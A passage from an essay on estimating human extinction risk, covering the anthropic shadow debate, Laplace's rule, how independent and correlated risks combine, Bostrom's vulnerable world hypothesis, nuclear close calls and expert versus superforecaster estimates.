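The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record with one catastrophe in 100 periods is evidence for the higher rate. The top row shows the far stronger evidence that they leave out.

Someone who had never heard of selection effects would compare the chances of getting one catastrophe in 100 periods at the two rates. These are 0.03% and 37%, and their ratio is again 1,250 to 1. The match is exact because, once we know that there was one catastrophe, the chance that humans survived it is 10% whether such catastrophes are common or rare. Knowing that they survived therefore gives us no information about the rate beyond what we learn from the count.

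A longer model in the 2010 paper leads to the same result. It has *N* occasions for disaster, each with a probability *α* of a disaster and a probability *β* that the disaster is fatal. The chance that observers survive and find *k* disasters is the ordinary chance of *k* disasters in *N* trials, multiplied by (1 − *β*)ᵏ. Because that last factor does not contain *α*, anyone who uses this equation to estimate *α* will get the standard estimate, with no correction for the shadow.

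Thomas thinks misleading comparisons make the anthropic shadow seem plausible. Suppose David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. He would have learned a great deal if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100. An air force that studies only returning bombers is in the same position as David with his centenarians. It is harder to say whether humanity's position is like that or like the case of the young people.

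### Existing and surviving

A defender of the anthropic shadow can argue that the prisoner's case differs decisively from ours, because the prisoner was alive before the shots, while no human was alive before most of the catastrophes that might have prevented our evolution. The prisoner has learned that a living person did not die, but we have learned only that we exist, and we could never have learned the opposite.

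Suppose the prisoner later has a daughter, who would never have been born if the marksmen had hit him. If one's own existence is never evidence, he should be nearly certain that the guns held blanks, while she should still think the odds are 999 to 1 that they held live ammunition. It is hard to see what could justify this disagreement, since she knows everything he knows about the guns, the squad and the outcome.

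Thomas makes this argument with two characters, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth and exists only because no past eruption was fatal. Jill belongs to a population on Mars that was never in danger. She studies Earth's history and can count its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. If Jack and Jill have all the same facts, including the fact that they both exist, the only thing Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack", which is equally likely whatever the rate of eruptions. Jack should therefore agree with Jill that Earth's survival is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

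The argument relies on a premise about Jill. Thomas assumes that someone who knows the chance of an eruption should expect one with exactly that probability, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas defends this but concedes that philosophers disagree about it. The two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence treat such cases differently:

- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class, in whichever world is real.
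- The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers.

In a simple example, a planet will have at most two generations of equal size. A disaster between them has either an 80% or a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. You find yourself in the second generation. The chance of anyone getting this far was 20% if the disaster was the deadlier kind and 80% if it was the milder kind. By ordinary statistics, the probability that it was the deadlier kind therefore falls from 50% to 20%.

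Both rules give this answer. Under self-sampling, if the planet survives, you have an even chance of being in the second generation, which halves both numbers and leaves their ratio unchanged. Under self-indication, the numbers are 20% and 80% again. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, the economist Philip Trammell also finds that neither rule supports the shadow.

The answer can change if the universe contains a vast number of such planets and they all face the same unknown hazard. Some second-generation observers will then exist whichever kind of hazard it is. The table gives the probability, for a second-generation observer, that the hazard is the deadlier kind.

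| Rule | One planet | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 20% | 20% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 20% | 27% |
| Self-sampling from the second generation only | 20% | 50% |

The 50% in the bottom row shows the shadow at full strength, since survival has not changed the probability at all. Crisford concludes that the shadow depends on two assumptions, that there are many inhabited planets and that you may compare yourself only with observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is hard even to define, since nobody knows which stage of an alien history corresponds to ours. Crisford also argues against the shadow by citing Bostrom's own view, in the book *Anthropic Bias*, that a scientifically respectable conclusion should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class.

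The 27% in the middle row comes from a different argument, the doomsday argument. According to this argument, we would be surprisingly early among all the people who ever live if humanity had a long future, so we should expect a shorter one. Bostrom rejects it because it also depends on the choice of reference class.

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) shows the same contrast mathematically for the origin of life. Suppose an outsider starts by treating every probability of life as equally likely, then inspects one planet and finds life there. The outsider's average estimate rises from a half to two thirds. An inhabitant of one of very many planets who uses one of the paper's rules learns nothing about that probability from being alive.

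Even with many planets and the narrowest reference class, the shadow arises only if the hazard is the same everywhere. The risk from supervolcanoes depends on a planet's interior, so it can differ between planets. If half of all planets are calm, with a 20% chance of extinction, and half are violent, with an 80% chance, then 80% of the second generation will live on calm planets. Under any of the rules in the table, someone in that generation should be 80% confident of living on a calm planet.

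This also answers a question that the blogger Scott Alexander raised about Thomas's paper. Most planets probably can't support life, so we would be wrong to infer that planets are usually hospitable because ours is. Alexander asked why we may then infer anything from the absence of catastrophes. In both cases we learn about our own planet. The Earth has a breathable atmosphere and has had few sterilising disasters. Neither fact shows that other planets are like it, but a forecast of human survival needs only the facts about the Earth.

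The strongest remaining case for the anthropic shadow is a hazard fixed by the laws of physics, such as vacuum decay, but the dispute makes little practical difference there. Tegmark and Bostrom do not count survival as evidence, and they put the average time between such events above 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas counts survival and gets 4.5 billion years.

Thomas also objects to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction for the time observers take to appear, because it assumes that humans became observers at all. Thomas argues that the long wait for observers is a discovery about the past like any other, and so counts as evidence of low risk. Including that evidence removes the correction and restores their original bound of 1 in 14,000 per year.

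Each side has conceded part of the other's case. Ćirković and colleagues accept that astronomical evidence can make an estimate nearly free of the bias. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories, and that a record with no fatal events does not imply zero risk. A coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row probably still has some small chance of landing heads. One commenter on Crisford's essay defended the shadow, arguing that we only see worlds with survivors in them and so our calculations should assume survival, but later withdrew the argument.

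More recent work is mostly about what one's own existence can be evidence for. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection effects work the same way for any set of things and need no special theory of observers. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but denies that this explains why life exists. Both are closer to Thomas's position than to Torres's.

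The critics seem to me to have the better of the argument.

### Could a lucky world be a fragile one?

A planet that has survived against the odds may also be easy to push into catastrophe. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks its direct effect is fairly harmless. Suppose the Earth's core contained a natural nuclear reactor with an even chance of exploding and sterilising the planet in every 100 million years. The Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would have been about one in 35 trillion, but it would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years. If there were an even chance of an explosion every ten million years, the chance of surviving this long would have been one in 10¹³⁵, but ten million years would be ample time for humans to settle other planets.

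Turchin worries that human activity could set off a catastrophe that is long overdue. An overinflated balloon might hold for a while if nobody touches it, but a pin will burst it at once. Turchin calls this condition anthropic fragility. It requires a quantity that builds up over time, like the pressure in the balloon, and a threshold beyond which disaster follows. It also requires that humans can push the quantity towards the threshold and don't know where the threshold is, because no observer has survived crossing it.

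Turchin's main example is the climate. In some models, a planet like the Earth can flip into a "moist greenhouse" with an average temperature of about 65°C. If the Earth has avoided this partly by luck, the tipping point may be closer than the Earth's history suggests, and modest warming might reach it. Turchin therefore wants researchers to prepare methods of cooling the planet in an emergency.

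But luck does not always leave damage behind. A tank that survives a dozen battles because every shell missed it enters the next one in the same condition as a tank that has never fought. Turchin accepts this for some dangers, such as asteroids. The Earth may have been lucky to avoid large impacts, but humans have no realistic way of making one more likely by accident. The imaginary reactor is also like the tank if its chance of exploding stays constant, and it becomes like the balloon only if fuel builds up inside it. So an argument for fragility has to identify what has been building up, which cannot be inferred from how long the Earth has survived.

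The argument also depends on the Earth having been lucky, which critics of the shadow doubt. Turchin imagines two universes, one in which planets have an even chance of being sterilised every 100 million years and one in which they have the same chance every 200 million years. After 4.5 billion years, the calmer universe would have about six million times as many living planets, so an observer would be much more likely to live there. (Turchin's figure of 500 million times is an arithmetical error.) Turchin replies that even the calmest habitable planets may be fairly dangerous, so some luck is unavoidable. That is possible, but it needs its own evidence.

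Part of Turchin's worry holds even if the anthropic shadow argument is wrong. The Earth's climate may have natural feedbacks that have kept it stable through billions of years of gradual change and occasional shocks. That history is good evidence that the feedbacks can cope with the kinds of disturbance that have already happened, but much weaker evidence that they could cope with a faster rise in carbon dioxide than any before.

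## How new technologies break the forecast

Even if selection effects did not bias the record, the forecast of a 0.05% extinction risk per century would depend on the next century being like the last 2,000 centuries. In nearly all of those, nobody could start a nuclear war or engineer a virus.

### Starting the record in 1945

One way to fix the forecast is to count only the years since humans became able to destroy themselves. If that period began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, it has lasted 81 years. With a uniform prior over the yearly risk, the rule of succession gives an 82/182 chance of surviving another hundred years. The chance of extinction in that time is then 100/182, or about 55%, roughly 1,100 times the figure from the full record.

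The estimate depends on the starting date. After *n* years of survival from that date, the rule gives a 100/(*n* + 101) chance of extinction in the next hundred years.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| First civilisations | 10,000 | 1% |
| Watt's steam engine | 250 | 28% |
| First atomic bomb | 81 | 55% |
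| A technology invented last year | 1 | 98% |

We should be suspicious of the last row because the rule gives the same 98% for a new pathogen as for a new kind of toaster. Its only input is that one year has passed without extinction.

Neither 0.05% nor 55% is a real forecast. We get 0.05% only if we assume that the nuclear age is as safe as the Stone Age, and 55% only if we ignore everything we know about bombs and viruses except how long they have been around.

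The 55% estimate also depends heavily on the prior, which matters far more after 81 years of survival than after 200,000. Putting the uniform prior on the risk per century, rather than per year, lowers the estimate to 36%. A prior on the yearly risk that favours probabilities near 0 and 1 gives 33%.

We can also use the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural risk to see which levels of risk the 81 years since 1945 rule out. At a yearly risk of 1 in 35, humanity would have had about a one in ten chance of surviving that long, so by their looser standard the risk is unlikely to be higher. But a yearly risk of 1 in 35 means a 94% chance of extinction per century, so this bound is almost useless. Our survival is also consistent with a yearly risk of one in a million.

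A more promising approach is to forecast natural and new dangers separately. The long record still shows that the natural dangers are small. For the new ones, we need evidence about how each works, and then a way to combine the results.

### How the paths add up

Let *p*₁ be the chance that one extinction path, such as an engineered pandemic, kills everyone this century, *p*₂ the chance for another path, and so on. Humanity survives only if it avoids all of them. If the paths are independent, the total risk from *k* paths is

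*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ).

If ten independent paths to existential catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the total risk is 9.6%. With twenty paths, it is 18.2%. People may misjudge the total partly because each path looks unlikely on its own.

*Extinction of the human species* reports Ord's estimates for the coming century, which show how a few causes can account for most of the risk. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at about one in six, or 17%. He gives one in ten for artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, which combine to 13% if they are independent. All other causes need to contribute only about 4%. Natural causes, at one in 10,000, barely affect the total.

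These figures are largely matters of judgement, and other researchers disagree with them. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is too high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the chance of full extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", but do not rule it out. The formula's result is only as reliable as the figures we put into it.

Real paths are not independent either. Good relations between the great powers would make both nuclear war and biological war less likely, so these dangers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the coming century has a 10% chance of being hostile, and each of ten paths has a 10% chance of causing extinction in a hostile century and no chance in a friendly one. Each path still has a 1% chance overall, but the total risk is 6.5% (a tenth of 1 − 0.9¹⁰), instead of the 9.6% it would be if the paths were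 independent. If the ten dangers always struck together, the total would be only 1%. However the paths are related, the total cannot exceed 10%, the sum of the separate risks.

Correlation can therefore lower the total, provided that the separate figures are right. But those figures may be too low if someone estimated each path as though the others didn't exist. Suppose a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century. Neither could kill everyone alone, but if both happened, they would do so half the time. Adding up the risk from each disaster alone would give a total of zero. The real risk is 0.5% if the two disasters are independent, and 2.5% if half of all nuclear wars lead to such a pandemic.

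*Extinction of the human species* gives the example of people being unable to divert an asteroid because they are still recovering from a nuclear war. It also cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that such interactions weaken the estimates of natural risk. Early humans did not depend on power grids or global supply chains, so their survival does not show how well a society that depends on these systems would cope with a supervolcanic eruption.

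Listing more scenarios does not in itself increase the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 interrelated ways in which a nuclear war could begin, including false alarms, escalation from a conventional war and a terrorist attack that a state mistakes for an enemy strike. A reader who gave each of the 14 a 1% chance would get a total of 13%. But a reader who already put the chance of nuclear war at 2% has no reason to raise it just because the list is long. The 14 scenarios divide up the same 2%, unless one of them is a danger they had overlooked.

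### Technology also closes paths

New inventions can remove old dangers. A spacecraft could deflect an asteroid, and a vaccine could stop a plague. As VICE points out, scientists and governments contained outbreaks of SARS and Ebola that might otherwise have become global disasters. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century.

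However, protecting us from natural dangers can reduce extinction risk only slightly, because the evidence suggests that those dangers are small. Inventions that abolished every natural danger tomorrow would lower extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points per century on Ord's estimate, or 0.05 on Laplace's rule. A single new path to extinction with a 1% chance per century would add 20 to 100 times as much risk as those inventions removed.

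Protection against the dangers of other technologies could reduce risk far more than protection against natural dangers. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would help against engineered diseases as well as natural ones, and humanity's survival before modern technology sets no limit on how much of the engineered risk they could remove.

Most new dangers would also fall short of extinction. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, in every kind of environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Even the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas, which may have killed 90% of the indigenous population, left survivors. *Extinction of the human species* calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several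 disasters in combination.

Suppose a severe engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of happening this century, and one in 1,000 such pandemics would kill everyone. A 10% chance of such a pandemic would be terrible, but it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

Some possible inventions might get past the usual obstacles to extinction. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group thinks such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat them. Nobody has made mirror bacteria yet, and if the warning works, the scientists will have identified the danger and helped prevent it before anyone could create them.

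### The number of people with access

The danger from a technology depends on who can use it. A virus in a freezer, for example, is harmless until someone releases it. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that researchers had studied dangerous tools closely but neglected the people who might use them. Torres compares two imaginary worlds. One has many weapons that could wipe out its inhabitants, who almost never use violence. The other has only one such weapon, but its inhabitants are warlike. The second world is more dangerous, although counting only weapons would suggest the opposite.

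Torres then imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button. To press it on purpose, a person would have to want both themselves and everyone else to die. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and be alive afterwards. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 12 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, expected its own members to survive the apocalypse. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 but did not try to kill the rest of humanity. Torres knows of no notable group that has had both aims.

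Individuals have come closer. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who killed 13 people and then themselves at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have pressed the button. Such people are extremely rare, but if one person in ten million would press it, that is about 800 people in a world of eight billion.

Many more people could cause a catastrophe by accident. Torres describes how an American government laboratory contaminated a sample of fairly mild flu with a strain of bird flu that had killed 386 people. If professionals in regulated laboratories make such mistakes, hobbyists with the same tools would presumably make more.

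The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns the effect of wider access into a formula. The model has two inputs:

- *E* is the number of people, groups or states that can end civilisation.
- *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, by accident or on purpose.

Each acts independently, and the first use ends civilisation. The chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is therefore

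*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

This is the earlier formula for combining independent paths, with one factor for every person in every year. Setting *C*(*y*) to a half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If a hundred times as many people gain access, the median survival time falls to a hundredth of what it was, unless each person is also a hundred times less likely to use the weapon.

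Sotos estimates that *E* is now about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology could raise it, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The papers carried about 1.56 million different author names, and nearly 180,000 of these appeared on at least five papers. These people cannot end civilisation today, but their number roughly indicates how many could if someone discovered a way that needed only ordinary laboratory skills.

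Sotos discusses the combinations in the top and bottom rows of the table. The other rows give the formula's results for larger groups.

| People with access | Yearly chance that each one uses it | Median survival | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 690 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 7 years | 5 weeks |
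| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 690 years | 10 years |

Sotos guesses that one million people might work with engineered viruses if hospitals everywhere began designing custom viruses for cancer patients. These results also assume that the number of people with access stays the same. If it grew by 1% a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 195.

The weakest assumption is that the weapon never fails. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the median would rise from 690 years to 690,000. Sotos also defines the end of civilisation as the point when it can no longer communicate with other stars. A society could lose that ability and still have billions of members, so the model's results are not estimates of extinction risk, though Sotos notes that one could define the endpoint as extinction instead.

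Sotos generalises an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, in which each attack is less deadly. Cooper's 2013 model has ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That implies around 1,000 attacks in the first year, but the population took 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, Cooper's threshold for extinction. In such a model, attacks become rarer as the population shrinks because they also kill potential attackers.

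Sotos calls the short survival times a best case, arguing that letting *P* vary around its average would make them shorter. This is right if some people are more dangerous than others. But if the variation reflects our uncertainty about how dangerous people in general are, it makes survival times longer. If *E* × *P* is 0.001, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%. If we instead think *E* × *P* is equally likely to be 0.002 or zero, the average is the same but the chance is 57%.

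In the formula, defences lower *E* by taking away people's power to end civilisation. Sotos doubts that they would arrive in time. Influenza A alone has about 880 million variants that differ from a common ancestor by two genetic letters, and although few would behave differently, a defence against one attack may not work against the next. Doctors would also have to detect an attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease took hold. This is a serious difficulty, but it depends on how fast medicine improves, which the model does not predict.

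### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and none has been black, which Bostrom attributes to luck. In Laplace's urn, the balls represent centuries and each is put back after it is drawn, whereas people cannot un-invent a technology.

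Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But Szilard could not have known this. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Some people would have used the method out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

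The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

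- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global problems that require states to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Technologies that make destruction easy are only one kind of black ball. A weapon that reliably disarmed the enemy could tempt states to strike first. Another technology could give millions of people an incentive to each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment could also carry a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom suggests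 we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened humanity with extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

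Laplace's rule implies that after so many harmless draws from this urn, the next invention is very unlikely to be a black ball. But people now invent things much faster than they used to. If the next century brings as many inventions as all of history so far, the rule gives a 50% chance that at least one of them will be black. If it brings a tenth as many, the chance is 9%. These figures are no more trustworthy than the 55% above. We get them from the same unbroken record that gave a risk of 0.05%, by counting inventions instead of years.

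*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a planet whose inhabitants could have a perfect safety record and still be in great danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they can ignite the sand. Burning magnesium is hot enough to split carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet.

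Nielsen accepts that if no simple recipe for disaster has occurred naturally in the past four billion years, that is some evidence that none exists. But he points out that new arrangements of matter arise by chance extremely slowly, and a person who understands chemistry or biology doesn't search at random. No atomic bomb ever arose naturally. Even in 1945, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about conventional explosives, was sure that the bomb would not go off.

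In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković says he thinks the urn is too crude a model, because engineers build on existing technology in steps that others can follow rather than drawing inventions blindly. He therefore proposes that researchers map the technologies that known science allows, find the black balls and avoid developing them. The call to stop work on mirror bacteria is a small-scale example. Ćirković admits that a full map would be very hard to make. It would also be a list of ways to destroy civilisation, so someone would have to keep it safe.

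The number of people who want to destroy civilisation can also change. Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of them. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. In Sotos's terms, technology changes *E*, but politics can also change *P*.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a different objection, that a ball can change colour after someone has drawn it. Later inventions can make earlier ones less dangerous, so the draws are not independent. A virus that would have devastated the world in 1900 might cause only a brief outbreak in a world with rapid vaccines. Bostrom's own account allows for this, since it describes vulnerabilities that close when protection becomes affordable. But a technology can also become more dangerous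 after its discovery. A published genome is harmless while nobody can turn it into a virus, and becomes more dangerous as the equipment for doing so gets cheaper. VICE recounts that journalists at the *Guardian* managed to order part of the smallpox genome by post in 2006.

Whether antidotes arrive in time depends on the order in which people invent things, which the argument from past survival does not help us predict. Bostrom favors much stronger policing and global governance as safeguards, including worldwide surveillance in some cases. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects these safeguards, arguing that a more powerful global government would increase the risk.

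### What nuclear close calls can show

Of the dangers created by new technologies, nuclear war has the most history to study. Selection effects distort this record fairly little, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945, but states may have come close several times.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails gives little information about how likely heads is, but we learn more if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling. It teetered badly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

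Hellman illustrates this kind of reasoning with the supersonic airliner Concorde. Until July 2000 Concorde had no fatal accidents, which made it look like the safest plane in the world. Then a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde had made so few flights that this one crash gave it the worst record of any airliner. The danger was visible earlier, because Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how likely a leak was to cause a fire, and a fire to cause a crash.

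Hellman concludes that the risk of nuclear war is on the order of 1% per year. At exactly 1%, a child born today who lives for 85 years would have a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war. The absence of one so far is only weak evidence against this estimate. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, and at 1% per year the chance of getting from then to 2026 without a nuclear war is 49%.

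It is hard to judge how close the close calls were. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the submarine would have fired it, relying on reports that the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo and another officer talked him out of using it. Baum and colleagues describe the same accounts but also cite a historian who found that the submarine never came close to firing. When accounts of an event conflict this much, any estimate of how likely a worse outcome was is very uncertain.

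Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war. Because that threat is uncertain, they decline to calculate an overall probability from the incidents. Other researchers disagree about what similar cases show. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and disaster had not been near. In a 2014 study, the think tank Chatham House treated cases of near nuclear use as a warning and said it expected similar incidents in the future. Both sides have a problem with sources, because people involved in near misses have reasons to underreport them and occasionally to exaggerate them, as Bennett observes in the same volume as Hellman's chapter.

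Because none of a long list of incidents led to war, the typical incident was probably not very close to doing so, although one or two may have been. If each of 60 incidents had had an even chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about one in 10¹⁸. At 5% each, it would have been about one in 22, and at 1% each, 55%. CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash* similarly argues that most of the early steps towards a nuclear war have happened repeatedly, and that people have usually stopped them from going further.

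But small chances add up if incidents keep happening. If each of the sixty incidents between 1945 and 2018 had a 1% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk would be about 0.8%, close to Hellman's estimate. If the chance were 0.1% per incident, the yearly risk would be about 0.08%, and the history of incidents without war would look much the same.

The risk of nuclear war also differs from the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team predicts much less smoke. The review considers it unlikely that such a war would cause extinction directly. If one nuclear war in 200 did so, a 1% yearly risk of war would mean an extinction risk of about 0.5% per century, ten times what Laplace's rule gives for all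 dangers together. The one in 200 is invented for the example, and there is no history of nuclear wars from which to estimate a better number.

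## Whether people underestimate the risk, and what would make them

To claim that people underestimate the risk of extinction, we need a figure to compare their beliefs with. Nobody knows the true risk, so writers who make this claim usually compare the public's beliefs with specialists' estimates. But specialists disagree, sometimes by factors of hundreds, and some of their best-known estimates are not about extinction.

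### Estimates of the total risk

Ord's one in six is probably the most famous estimate. It covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so Ord must put the chance of extinction lower, and anyone who quotes the figure as a one in six chance that everybody dies is exaggerating it.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, forecast the risk of extinction separately. Some of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as nuclear weapons, pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI), and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years ahead. They first gave their forecasts in private and then debated them online in teams. The organisers paid cash prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

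In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of the world's population died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion of the results.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
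| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters' estimate, but their estimate of the chance of extinction was six times the superforecasters'. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe.

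Months of debate did little to bring the groups closer to agreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, recalls experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, but the superforecasters' fell too, from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. This bias is less likely to be exposed when nobody will learn who was right for decades.

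The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters and the experts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But participants who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view about extinction, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which group to believe about it.

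Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. This rule is much like the argument from past survival, and it did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. We should expect a few years without such events whether they are rare or extremely rare. Even if the experts' estimate of 6% is right and the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the chance of extinction in the four years since the tournament was only about 0.3%.

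The experts may also have been unusually worried people. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are probably not typical of their professions.

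Estimates of the risk from AI can depend a lot on who is asked. In 2023 researchers asked people who work on AI how likely it was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event, gave a median answer of around 50%. Advances in AI since 2023 and the slightly different wording may explain some of the difference, but people who attend a public event on AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

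Concern is also linked to knowledge. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest forecasts, from May and June 2026, of the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. In a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. In a scenario where AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance from AI at 2%.

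None of these is an estimate of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate for extinction was three tenths of their estimate for catastrophe, and applying that ratio to the 15% figure would give 4.5%. This conversion is only a rough guide, because the 15% came from different experts answering a different question.

### What the public believes

The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates the same questions about extinction. Their median answers were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts', so on this evidence the public does not underestimate the risk.

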